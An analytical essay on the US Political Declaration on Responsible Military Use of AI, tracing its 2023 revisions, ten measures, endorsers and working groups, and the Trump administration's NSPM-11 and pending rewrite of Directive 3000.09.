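# Should the United States Stay Committed to Its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI?

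## What the Declaration asks of a military

The U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* is a non-binding list of practices for armed forces that build or use artificial intelligence (AI). The United States wrote it, launched it in February 2023, revised it that November and persuaded more than fifty states to endorse it. Washington has since stopped promoting it. *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, a February 2026 article in Just Security, dates the halt to the change of administration in 2025. Whether the United States should stay committed depends a good deal on the Declaration's contents, which are fairly detailed on testing and training but do not specify when a machine may fire.

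### From twelve practices to ten measures

The United States released the first version of the Declaration on 16 February 2023 in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea organised. The Declaration was separate from the summit's own general call to action, and more specific. According to Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026), the US hoped to "define in far more granular detail" what irresponsible state behaviour with the technology looks like. As late as 30 October 2023, a legal journal's note, *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), reported that no other state had publicly joined. Two days later Vice President Kamala Harris announced a first group of about thirty endorsing states. The revised text is dated 9 November.

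Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* printed the twelve practices of February in full, so the two versions can go side by side. Ten of the twelve survive, reworded, as the measures lettered A to J. A promise to keep talking moved out of the list and into a set of pledges at the end. The passage on nuclear weapons disappeared. These are the changes that matter most:

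| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Human control over all actions critical to a decision to use them | No mention |
| Human judgment | "Appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Appropriate care" |
| Military AI principles | Adopt, publish and implement them | Adopt and implement them |
| Auditing | Auditable methods, data and documentation | The same, but transparent to and auditable by the state's own defence personnel |
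| Automation bias | No mention | Training should reduce it |
| Protection of civilians | Comply with the law | Comply, and consider using AI to protect civilians better |
| Shutdown | Build in the ability to switch off a misbehaving system | Adopt "appropriate safeguards", with shutdown as an example |
| Exports | Discuss how the practices apply to exports of military AI | No mention |

Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, judged every change except the nuclear one to be an improvement or very minor. That is fair for the new wording on automation bias and auditing, but too generous about the shutdown clause, which turned a property every system should have into one option among several. Depp also overlooks the removal of the phrase on human judgment, which was the closest the February text came to specifying how much a person must decide. Depp thought the revision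 had dropped the commitment to further talks, but the November text keeps it among the pledges and removes only the part about exports.

The February text included a passage, which drew headlines, calling on states to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to" decisions on using nuclear weapons. Depp attributes its removal to many of the states that Washington was courting, which believed that agreeing to rules for nuclear weapons would legitimise them. If that account, which names no particular government, is right, the passage was dropped because states without nuclear weapons objected, not because the United States changed its mind. US statements before and after the Declaration are consistent with this. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, finds the same wording in a 2022 paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States. In CSIS's *The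 State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), Michael Horowitz, then a senior Pentagon official, said that the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had made human involvement official US policy, and invited every nuclear-armed state to say the same. The Declaration's general measures on oversight and testing still apply to AI in nuclear command systems, as they do to any military AI, but a state can endorse the November text without promising to keep a human involved in decisions on using nuclear weapons.

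### Measures A to J

The Declaration counts as AI any machine's capacity to do work that would normally take human intelligence. It treats autonomy as a spectrum that involves a system operating without further human intervention after activation. These definitions cover much more than weapons. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) includes payroll, recruitment and the sorting of intelligence data. Both men were Pentagon advisers, and Shawn Steene had helped to develop the Declaration. Their commentary is useful for understanding what the drafters meant, but it openly aims to promote the Declaration.

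Measures A to C deal with law and senior oversight. Under A, a government that endorses the Declaration should ensure that its military adopts the principles. Measure B calls for steps such as legal reviews to keep the use of AI consistent with international law, above all international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Measure C calls for senior officials to oversee the development and deployment of AI with "high-consequence applications", including weapons. Steene and Jenks point out that C does not cover use. Once a system is in the field, its use falls under B and the measures on personnel, and C does not require senior officials to review how units use it.

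Measures D to G concern the people who build and operate the systems, and what they need to know. Under D, states should take proactive steps against unintended bias. The word "unintended" matters because bias can be deliberate, as in Steene and Jenks's example of promotion software that an army has tilted towards officers with language skills. Under E, relevant personnel should exercise appropriate care. Under F, methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation should be open to audit, but only by the state's own defence personnel, so foreign governments and journalists gain no right to inspect them.

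Under measure G, militaries should train anyone who uses or approves the use of military AI to understand what the system can and cannot do. They should understand it well enough to make judgments in context and to reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This bias can lead an operator to act on a wrong recommendation, or to miss something because the machine raised no alarm.

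Some evidence suggests that G addresses a real and treatable problem. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) had 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, classify aircraft as friendly or hostile from three visible features. The cadets then saw a recommendation from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries. In the easier rounds, where looking carefully was enough to find the answer, cadets switched to the algorithm's wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group did so in 9%. Counting only trials in which the algorithm was wrong, and adjusting for background, the estimates are 8.3% and 18.2%.

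This is encouraging, but it does not isolate the effect of training, because West Point selects its students and the public took the test in 2022, while the cadets took it in 2025. The cadets were also no better than the public at avoiding the opposite error, passing up correct advice (about 44% of trials in one group and 45% in the other). Horowitz also has a stake in the measure, since Penn Global's *Rules of Engagement* credits him with writing the Declaration while at the Pentagon.

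The last three measures are the most technical. Measure H calls for explicit, well-defined uses, and for systems designed to fulfil them. In Arms Control Today's *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control* (2024), Mallory Stewart, then the assistant secretary of state responsible for arms control, described the danger behind H, in which a military designs AI for one purpose and then moves it to another setting during operations without modifying it. Measure I calls for rigorous testing within those defined uses and throughout the system's life, with monitoring for systems that keep learning after deployment. Measure J calls for safeguards against failures, such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that does not behave as intended. Steene and Jenks read "appropriate" in both I and J as a sliding scale, with stricter tests and safeguards where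 a failure would do more harm.

### Six pledges and no legal duty

After the measures come six things that endorsing states "will" do, a firmer verb than the "should" of A to J. They will:

- implement the measures
- make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about how they are implementing it
- support other efforts towards responsible and lawful use
- continue discussions among themselves
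- promote, refine and add to the measures
- engage the rest of the world, including in other forums

Only the second could give outsiders something to check, but it sets no date or format, and each government decides what information is appropriate to release.

None of this is law. Steene and Jenks are explicit that the Declaration neither adds to nor alters a state's international obligations. Nobody signs or ratifies it, and it has no withdrawal clause and no body to hear complaints. Humanitarian law binds states anyway, endorsers or not, so an unlawful strike stays unlawful whatever software suggested the target. Stewart's case for starting with a voluntary text was that AI changes quickly and has no agreed definition, which makes it hard to write into a treaty. (Many states want a treaty on autonomous weapons regardless.)

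Endorsement adds a public statement that allies, legislators and critics can quote back at a government. The United States has no formal exit to take. A government that has lost interest can cancel the meetings, publish nothing and rewrite its internal rules without renouncing the Declaration, so staying committed has to mean carrying out the measures the Declaration lists.

### The Pentagon's own rules

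Most of the Declaration's measures were already U.S. policy. The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, and the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, reprints them. The directive took effect on 25 January 2023, three weeks before the Hague summit. The "equitable" principle, on unintended bias, is nearly word for word measure D. Measure F comes from "traceable", H and I from "reliable", and J from "governable". The "responsible" principle, on judgment and care, underlies E. The Pentagon's version is stricter in one respect, because "governable" still commits the department to building in the ability to disengage or deactivate systems, as the February version of the Declaration did.

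The directive also has provisions that the Declaration lacks. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Most autonomous weapon systems must also pass two senior reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding. Each review requires approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

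Some systems are exempt, such as supervised systems that defend a base against a mass missile attack, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. Horowitz told CSIS that the directive does not prohibit any weapon, although some people inside the Pentagon had believed it did.

The directive is binding on the department but covers only weapon systems, while the Declaration covers every military use of AI but is not binding. In 2023 the United States could meet most of the Declaration by following its own rules, so endorsing it required few changes. A good part of American compliance therefore depends on those rules staying in place, and a rewrite of the directive has now been ordered.

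### A worked example

To see how the measures would apply to a single tool, suppose an army has software that scans images and flags possible targets for a human operator. The images contain 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. The software flags 95% of the real targets and wrongly flags 5% of the other objects.

- Correct flags: 95% of 100 = 95
- False flags: 5% of 9,900 = 495
- Share of flags that are right: 95 / (95 + 495) = 95 / 590, or about 16%

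Roughly five in six of the tool's flags are wrong, even though it could truthfully be sold as 95% accurate. Real targets are rare, so a small error rate across a very large number of harmless objects produces many more false flags than correct ones.

If the same software is used where 5,000 of the 10,000 objects are real targets, it produces 4,750 correct flags and 250 false ones, so 95% of its flags are right. H and I matter together because of this difference between settings. If the army defined the intended use as the target-rich setting and tested the software only there, the results are very little help in predicting how it will perform in the first setting. H gives an officer grounds to object to moving it there, and Measure I would call for new tests under the new conditions.

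Training, which G covers, should teach operators that only 16% of the flags are correct, because an operator who has only heard "95%" will trust them far too much. Even trained operators will accept some false flags. If they did so at the 8.3% rate estimated for the West Point cadets, they would accept about 41 of the 495, and at the public's 18.2% they would accept about 90. Applying these rates here is only approximate, since the cadets had formed their own view before they saw the advice. J, which covers shutting down software that malfunctions, helps less than it seems to. A sudden jump in false flags would be a reason to shut the software down, but this tool produces 495 of them when it works as designed.

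The directive's senior reviews would not apply to this tool either. It only points out possible targets and leaves the choice to an operator, so it is not an autonomous weapon system. The Declaration does cover it, which is an advantage of its broader scope.

But an army could train its operators, test the software in the right setting, find the 16% figure, decide it was acceptable and keep using the software. The Declaration sets no accuracy threshold. Six of its ten measures depend on the word "appropriate" or "appropriately", and each state decides what that means. The text also doesn't require a person to approve each strike, so the army could later connect the flags directly to a weapon. That would require legal review under measure B and senior oversight under measure C, and the Pentagon would also have to complete the directive's reviews, but the Declaration doesn't ban any weapon.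 It also doesn't provide for inspections, so other governments would learn of the 16% figure only if the army chose to publish it.

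## Who endorsed it and what they did

Governments could endorse the Declaration with just a public statement, but carrying it out requires trained operators, test facilities, lawyers and auditors. Steene and Jenks treat that work as part of what a government accepts when it endorses. The work is much harder to track than the endorsements, partly because endorsing states met behind closed doors and partly because few have published anything about what they have done.

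### Counting the endorsers

Published totals differ mostly because some include the United States and others do not. In November 2023, Fox Business' *US initiative for 'responsible' military use of AI picks up support* reported that the number of endorsers had grown from the 31 countries Harris first announced to 45 foreign governments, all named in a U.S. State Department statement. Horowitz gave a total of 51 in January 2024, including the United States, according to DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new 'responsible AI' declaration*. That March, the law firm Akin Gump counted 54 endorsing states and the trade outlet Breaking Defense counted 53 "other nations", which is the same total once the United States is added. The last total, 58 at the end of December 2024, comes from Palayer and Bruun (2025), *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*,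 a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, and probably includes the United States.

| Date | Endorsing states, including the US |
|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | 32 |
| 13 November 2023 | 46 |
| January 2024 | 51 |
| March 2024 | 54 |
| End of December 2024 | 58 |

New endorsements slowed early, while the United States was still actively recruiting. Fourteen states joined in twelve days, eight more over the next four months, and only four in the rest of 2024.

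Of the 45 foreign governments on the November 2023 list, 28 belonged to NATO, and Norway and Poland were the only allies missing. Nine were other European states or their neighbours in the Caucasus, and four were close US partners in Asia and the Pacific (Australia, Japan, Singapore and South Korea). The remaining four were Liberia, Libya, Malawi and Morocco. No Latin American country was on the list, although Depp includes the Dominican Republic among the endorsers by March 2024. Horowitz was proud that the group was "not just the usual suspects", though only a few of its members were exceptions.

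Israel, India, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine, all important US partners, are not on that list. The absence of Israel and Ukraine matters more, since Palayer and Bruun cite the reported use of AI in Gaza and Ukraine as the reason the subject had become pressing. A set of good practices for military AI would benefit a lot from the participation of armies that use it in combat.

Three of the four have also withheld support from similar texts. Israel and India declined to back the outcome document of the 2024 REAIM summit, and Saudi Arabia abstained on UN resolutions on military AI in both 2024 and 2025. Ukraine, by contrast, co-sponsored the 2025 resolution and endorsed the 2026 REAIM document, so it had no obvious objection to texts of this kind. It may have been one of the dozen states that joined the Declaration after the November list came out, but its status is unclear because accounts of the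 later totals name few of the new members.

### One plenary and three working groups

The endorsing states held their first plenary on 19 and 20 March 2024, just outside Washington. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) records 161 participants from 60 countries. Of those countries, 46 had endorsed the Declaration, including the United States, and the other 14 came as observers. Eight other endorsing states did not attend.

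Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* gives the fullest account, based on interviews with two American officials. Madeline Mortelmans, then an acting assistant secretary of defense, wanted to show that the Declaration was "not just a piece of paper". Much of the agenda drew on the Pentagon's own methods. Matthew Kuan Johnson, the chief architect of its Responsible AI Toolkit, an online guide for officials, walked delegates through it and answered questions. Stewart thought the main attraction was the format, which let governments discuss their difficulties with each other in private.

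Delegates then divided nine of the ten measures among three working groups, leaving out Measure A, the general instruction to adopt the rest.

| Group | Leaders | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | H (defined uses), I (testing), J (safeguards) |
| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | E (appropriate care), F (auditable methods and documentation), G (training) |
| Oversight | Austria | B (legal reviews), C (senior oversight), D (unintended bias) |

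The United States led the work on the most technical measures, where Mortelmans thought it had a "particular comparative advantage". Austria was a bolder choice to lead the oversight group, which dealt with legal reviews. A month later it hosted a conference in Vienna on regulating autonomous weapons, with delegates from 144 countries. In the Geneva talks on such weapons that year, Austria argued that a system would breach humanitarian law if nobody could explain its behaviour or trace it back to a responsible person. The United States, which wrote the Declaration, disagreed. Austria's stricter view of the law could have led to either a useful argument or a stalemate in the group.

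There is little sign that it produced either. Palayer and Bruun describe the groups' task as holding technical exchanges, sharing best practices and developing technical standards. In October 2024 endorsing states held a side event at the UN called "Delivering Concrete Solutions". The UN's notice for it promised expert exchanges and capacity-building, which usually means helping less experienced militaries acquire skills and institutions. None of the groups is known to have published a standard, a test method or a report.

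The full membership was due to meet again in 2025 but almost certainly did not. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin review 2025's diplomacy on military AI in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2026) and record no plenary. Tobias Vestner and Simon Cleobury of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy confirmed in *AI in the Military Domain* (Just Security, July 2026) that the United States had "suspended its efforts" despite considerable support among like-minded states.

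The groups had about ten months before the US administration changed, a short time for governments to agree on technical standards. Private exchanges can also be useful without producing a document. For example, an officer who saw the toolkit in March 2024 may have adopted much of it back home. Johnson did report "incredibly positive feedback" from allies, but he was talking about his own product a few days after the meeting.

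### What changed at home

Good evidence that the Declaration changed a country's armed forces would be a policy that came after the endorsement, mentioned the Declaration and added something the country had not already promised elsewhere. Canada should be a good place to find one, since it endorsed the Declaration in 2023 and went on to co-lead the accountability group.

Canada did act, issuing a strategy for bringing AI into its armed forces (Department of National Defence, 2024). The ethics chapter, *Line of Effort 3*, directs officials to build on existing standards, such as NATO's principles for responsible use. NATO adopted those in 2021, more than a year before the Declaration existed. At the Seoul summit in September 2024, the defence minister promised that humans would "always remain at the forefront of significant decisions" (Department of National Defence, *Minister of National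 Defence Remarks*, 2024). This is a firmer promise about human decisions than any in the Declaration.

In 2025 the UN asked governments for their views on military AI. Canada's reply, *Canada's Views on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists principles close to the Declaration's, such as reliability and accountability, but never mentions the Declaration. Canada also asked for future UN resolutions to address automation bias, which had been part of its working group's brief under measure G. That request might reflect the group's work, but many governments and researchers worry about automation bias independently of the Declaration.

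So the Declaration mostly matched what Canada was doing anyway, and the same is probably true of many other endorsers. NATO members made up well over half of the November 2023 list, and they already had the alliance's principles. Japan's foreign ministry posted the U.S. State Department's text on its website, which helps meet the pledge to make the commitment public but doesn't show how Japanese forces test or use AI. If the Declaration changed practice anywhere, it was most likely in states outside such alliances with few rules of their own, perhaps Malawi or Bahrain, where there is also the least public evidence.

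This weakens the argument that the Declaration was raising standards across fifty-odd militaries. It does less to weaken the more modest argument that the Declaration gave officials from those militaries a forum to exchange information, though the forum closed before anyone could tell how useful it was.

### From Seoul to A Coruña

After the United States lost interest, its allies kept working on military AI in other forums. The main one was REAIM, where governments meet with companies, academics and campaigners.

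At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, 63 countries, including the United States, adopted a "Blueprint for Action" with 20 non-binding actions. The hosts planned a third summit for September 2025, then postponed it to February 2026. In the meantime, the Netherlands and South Korea took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where their December 2025 resolution set up three days of talks in Geneva. Bruun and colleagues report that the resolution passed by 167 votes to 5. The United States voted against it, alongside Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi.

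The third summit met in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Of the 85 countries there, 35 had endorsed the outcome document by the close, according to Waldersee's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu counted 40 later that month in RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). The list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* has since reached 45, still far fewer than endorsed the Seoul document. The United States had endorsed both earlier documents, and this was the first that neither it nor China endorsed.

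Thirty-four of the 45 foreign governments that had endorsed the Declaration by November 2023 are also on Spain's list, so most of the Declaration's early supporters were willing to endorse a text on responsible military AI that the United States had refused. The eleven missing from Spain's list include Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovakia. Spain's list also has eleven governments that were not on the 2023 list, among them Ukraine, Kenya, Pakistan, the Philippines and Switzerland.

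Several delegates told Waldersee that tension between Washington and Europe had made some countries reluctant to commit themselves. Relations had worsened in the weeks before A Coruña, when Europeans feared that the United States might annex Greenland. The missing Baltic states depend heavily on American protection, but all three had co-sponsored the UN resolution that the United States opposed, so they were not simply following its lead. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the summit process, told Waldersee that some governments were also reluctant because they disliked endorsing more concrete policies.

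*Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026) is fairly concrete. It calls for legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons and for audit trails throughout a system's life, much as measures B and F do, and it also covers risk assessment, testing and training. In places it goes further than the Declaration, for instance by asking for ways to report incidents and for protection against data poisoning, which is deliberate tampering with the data a system relies on. A government that endorsed both texts has therefore kept most of the Declaration's content in a newer commitment that does not depend on the United States.

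### Who could take over the exchanges

The allies have not replaced the working groups. Shortly after A Coruña, Horowitz and Kahn proposed in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that middle powers should lead REAIM and have it take on some of the capacity-building once done under the Declaration. The middle powers would keep inviting the United States and China without worrying much about whether either took part. Horowitz and Kahn think it would be a mistake to wait for Washington to settle on an approach, because armed forces are already fielding these systems with patchy policies and little chance to learn from one another. Horowitz is in effect asking other governments to save part of his own project, since he promoted the Declaration as a Pentagon official and worked towards its first plenary.

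Canada, Portugal and Austria led two of the three groups, covering six of the nine measures, and all three endorsed the A Coruña document. They could restart that work without anyone's permission. Restarting the assurance group would be harder, because the United States ran it and supplied much of the expertise, and its co-leader, Bahrain, is not on Spain's list. Ukraine could bring combat experience that the original endorsers lacked. REAIM would also need some government-only sessions, since a defence ministry is unlikely to describe its failed tests in front of campaigners and rival suppliers.

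Money and willingness are bigger problems. The Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body that came out of the first summit, recommended a permanent mechanism for dialogue and a central network of experts to spread knowledge. *Pathways to Action* includes neither, which Harjani and Liu attribute to governments' wariness of paying for new bodies. So the middle powers had passed over something close to Horowitz and Kahn's proposal about a week before it was published. Some of them are paying for similar work through the UN instead. UNODA's *Key Takeaways of The Military AI, Peace & Security Dialogues 2025* describes a series of dialogues that South Korea funded that year, including one on capacity-building. South Korea and Spain also paid for the regional consultations behind Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026).

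REAIM's future looked doubtful in February, when nobody had offered to host a fourth summit. In June, Kenya announced that it would host the summit in Nairobi in April 2027, the first to be held in Africa. *Kenya to host global military AI summit in 2027* (Etyang, 2026) reported that the country's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, promised a focus on practical implementation and capacity-building. This focus is close to what Horowitz and Kahn had asked for and to Harjani and Liu's advice that REAIM should stop concentrating on outcome documents.

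Kenya's offer means there will be another meeting, but it settles nothing else. At the Geneva talks in June 2026, most states wanted a new UN process open to every country. Vestner and Cleobury think REAIM's organisers now have to work out what their summits would add to that process. They suggest giving countries of the global south better access to the companies and other groups developing the technology. The Netherlands and South Korea are behind both REAIM and the UN effort. Small foreign ministries already struggle to staff existing meetings.

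## What the Trump administration has dropped and kept

A government can stay committed to the Declaration by keeping its endorsement in place, following the measures at home, or leading the diplomacy. The Trump administration has kept the endorsement but abandoned the diplomacy. Its record on following the measures at home is mixed, and much of it depends on a Pentagon directive whose replacement is overdue.

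### The endorsement and the diplomacy

The endorsement appears to stand. Vestner and Cleobury's account in Just Security of how the process stopped in 2025 mentions no formal withdrawal. President Trump also had an obvious opportunity to withdraw on 5 June 2026, when he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets policy for AI in military and intelligence agencies. The memorandum rescinds President Biden's equivalent, NSM-25, by name but never mentions the Declaration. Leaving the endorsement in place does the administration no harm, and a later president could restart the meetings without rejoining.

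The Trump administration ended the diplomacy deliberately, on principle. Vestner and Cleobury conclude that it has no interest in building international norms or helping other states apply principles of responsible AI. They cite its National Defense Strategy, which calls the "rules-based international order" a "cloud-castle" abstraction. The administration's refusal to endorse the A Coruña document fits their conclusion.

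NSPM-11 fits it too. It gives the State Department one diplomatic task, which is to develop a strategy for working with allies against threats from foreign AI. The strategy includes sharing some of what US intelligence learns about foreign AI. Allies might find that useful, but they wouldn't learn from it how the Pentagon tests its own systems, which was the kind of thing the working groups existed to discuss.

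### "Any lawful use"

The Pentagon issued a new AI strategy on 9 January 2026. According to Vestner and Cleobury, it mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism". The only limit it sets on the use of AI is "any lawful use".

That standard covers little beyond most of measure B, on compliance with international law. The other measures call for steps that the law mostly doesn't spell out, such as testing a system in the setting where troops will use it. An army could lawfully use the image-scanning software from the worked example, in which 16% of flags were correct, if people checked the flags carefully enough. Under the Declaration, the army should still have defined the software's use, tested it for that use and trained the operators. A general-purpose model that the Pentagon buys for any lawful use has no defined use, so the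 department can meet measure H only if someone there defines one for each task.

The phrase was at the centre of a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The Pentagon wanted the model for "all lawful purposes". Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, writes that Anthropic refused to drop two contractual limits, on lethal autonomous weapons and on domestic mass surveillance. His account appears in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, which he and Horowitz wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous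 Weapon Systems* (2026).

The Declaration does not cover this dispute, because its measures apply to governments and not to the terms that suppliers set. But the Pentagon was objecting to limits stricter than the law, and most of the Declaration's measures are too, although the United States wrote those itself.

### NSPM-11 beside the measures

Critics read NSPM-11 as a retreat. *Speed Over Caution* (2026), in Small Wars Journal, describes a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. EPIC, a civil liberties group, dismisses the memorandum's language on rights as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). But Horowitz finds "more continuity than change" in it, and as a former senior Pentagon official under Biden, he had little reason to favor the Trump administration. Comparing the memorandum with the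 declaration's measures supports him on testing and safeguards, but much less on the rest.

| Measure | Closest provision in NSPM-11 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| B (legal reviews) | Systems must operate in line with applicable laws and policies | Legal reviews, humanitarian law |
| C (senior oversight) | Commanders and agency heads remain accountable | Senior review of high-consequence systems |
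| D (unintended bias) | No "ideological bias" | Accidental bias in data or design |
| E (appropriate care) | None | Care or judgment by the people using AI |
| F (auditable methods) | A governance policy with reporting requirements | Auditable data and documentation |
| G (training) | A curriculum covering AI's capabilities and limitations | Automation bias |
| H (defined uses) | AI "optimized for their intended use" | A duty to define the use explicitly |
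| I (testing) | Standard test methods and a test range | Little of substance |
| J (safeguards) | Ability to monitor a system and take corrective action | Shutdown, by name |

The accountability provision in the White House memorandum is narrow. It holds commanders responsible for "these obligations", and the ones listed just before it cover censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and Americans' privacy. None of them concerns whom the military strikes abroad. The memorandum mentions human oversight only to criticize America's competitors for having little regard for it.

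Spending is a better guide to whether the administration will keep its promises on testing. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its operational test office by two-thirds. Other parts of the department also test weapons, so the cut doesn't prove that testing will shrink, but it fits poorly with an order for more rigorous testing. More broadly, Horowitz questions whether anyone trusts this White House to carry out a policy on responsible AI, however well written.

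### The overdue rewrite of Directive 3000.09

Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, so the new version was due on 3 September 2026. By early December, there was no public report of one. The department may have finished an update without announcing it, but the latest known version is still the January 2023 text, and nobody outside the department can say what the rewrite changes.

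The rewrite matters because the US relies on the directive for much of its compliance with the Declaration. Dropping one of the two senior reviews would weaken compliance with measure C, and loosening the testing rules would weaken compliance with measure I. Officials could make both changes without mentioning the Declaration.

The rewrite could also broaden the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is a weapon system in its own right. If the new directive adopted that view, it could, depending on the wording, cover tools like the image-scanning software, which the 2023 directive doesn't. The House Armed Services Committee wants the directive to cover mission planning too. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson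 Institute called that a "big change." Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that updating the definitions would be enough.

The Pentagon's public description of the directive doesn't help much in predicting how it will change. An official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. But the 2023 text allows autonomous weapon systems without a human in the loop, provided that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". If the new directive did require a human in the loop, it would be much stricter than the old one.

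Meanwhile the Pentagon is building the organisation that will use these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that Vincent obtained. The memo sets 1 October 2027 as the start date for a new command for drones and other unmanned systems. The department needs legislation to create the command in full. According to the memo, if Congress doesn't provide it, the defense secretary can delegate the authorities already available.

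### Questions and bills in Congress

A week after NSPM-11, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, sent Hegseth six questions about the rewrite. Gallego (2026) asked:

- how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including from AI targeting recommendations
- whether the Pentagon had assessed if adversaries want to use accidents with autonomous weapons to cost the United States its access to allied territory
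- how it was balancing speed against enemy manipulation of its systems
- what protects civilians in countries that host US forces
- whether the Pentagon briefs allies on autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory
- who is responsible for limiting civilian harm

The question about access to allied territory is the most original. A host government might close a base or its airspace after an American weapon killed its citizens, so an enemy would have a strong incentive to trick a hastily fielded system into making such a mistake. Gallego wanted answers by 26 June and had received none when he spoke to NOTUS in mid-June.

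Congress could also take some of the decision away from the Pentagon. In a letter to both armed services committees, the advocacy group ARI (2026) complained that "appropriate levels of human judgment" is undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. The Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June, partly addresses both problems. It keeps the phrase but, according to the Arms Control Association, adds requirements for human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the system, and records of how it selected its targets. It would also write the directive's review process into law and create a database of failures and near misses.

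The Senate committee's draft would also ban the use of AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. This would hold the Pentagon to a stricter standard than the Declaration, which no longer includes its nuclear passage. The text largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted.

The House committee's draft requires less than the Senate's. It would mostly require the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues. On 22 October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to put strong guardrails in the bill, so the provisions were not yet settled. If the Senate version becomes law, it would protect several of the measures better than the Declaration can, because a president can ignore a political declaration but needs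 Congress to repeal a law.

### The argument from speed

The administration's case against restraints runs roughly as follows:

1. The side with the better military AI will win wars.
2. Restraints slow the adoption of AI.
3. So the United States should remove the restraints.

Trump's position is milder than the blunt version, since NSPM-11 targets only "unnecessary barriers" and orders a good deal of testing. The blunt version is still worth examining because only it would justify dropping the Declaration.

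Some evidence suggests that AI makes armed forces faster. According to NOTUS, Claude reportedly helped organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. But striking more targets in a day does not prove that AI decides who wins. Hegseth named the project to build the new drone command after Agincourt, where English longbows beat a larger French army in 1415, but as Vincent points out, France went on to win the Hundred Years' War.

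The claim that restraints slow adoption has much less evidence behind it. It is plausible, since two rounds of approval by three senior officials must take some time. But neither NSPM-11 nor the accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, names a system that the rules delayed or estimates the time lost. One of the fact sheet's main complaints, dependence on single vendors, is about purchasing. Confusion may have caused some of any delay, since Horowitz describes Pentagon staff who wrongly believed that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons banned certain weapons. Clearer wording would fix that without removing any safeguard.

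The claim is even weaker as an argument against the Declaration itself, which has no approval procedure. Any delay comes from domestic rules, which the administration can change, and is changing, without withdrawing its endorsement. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology will be outdated within six months. That is a good reason to review the directive every year, as Trump has ordered, but a poor reason to drop the Declaration, because its measures don't name any technology more specific than AI.

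Even if AI wins wars and restraints slow it down, dropping the restraints makes sense only if the time saved is worth more than the failures they would have prevented. Nguyen rejects the choice between fast adoption with few guardrails and no adoption at all, and reads NSPM-11 as requiring both speed and safeguards. A stronger form of this reply is that tested systems spread faster, because commanders will use equipment they trust and avoid equipment whose failures have embarrassed them. This is reasonable, but Nguyen offers no figures on how quickly tested and untested systems reach units, and the administration's claim lacks data too.

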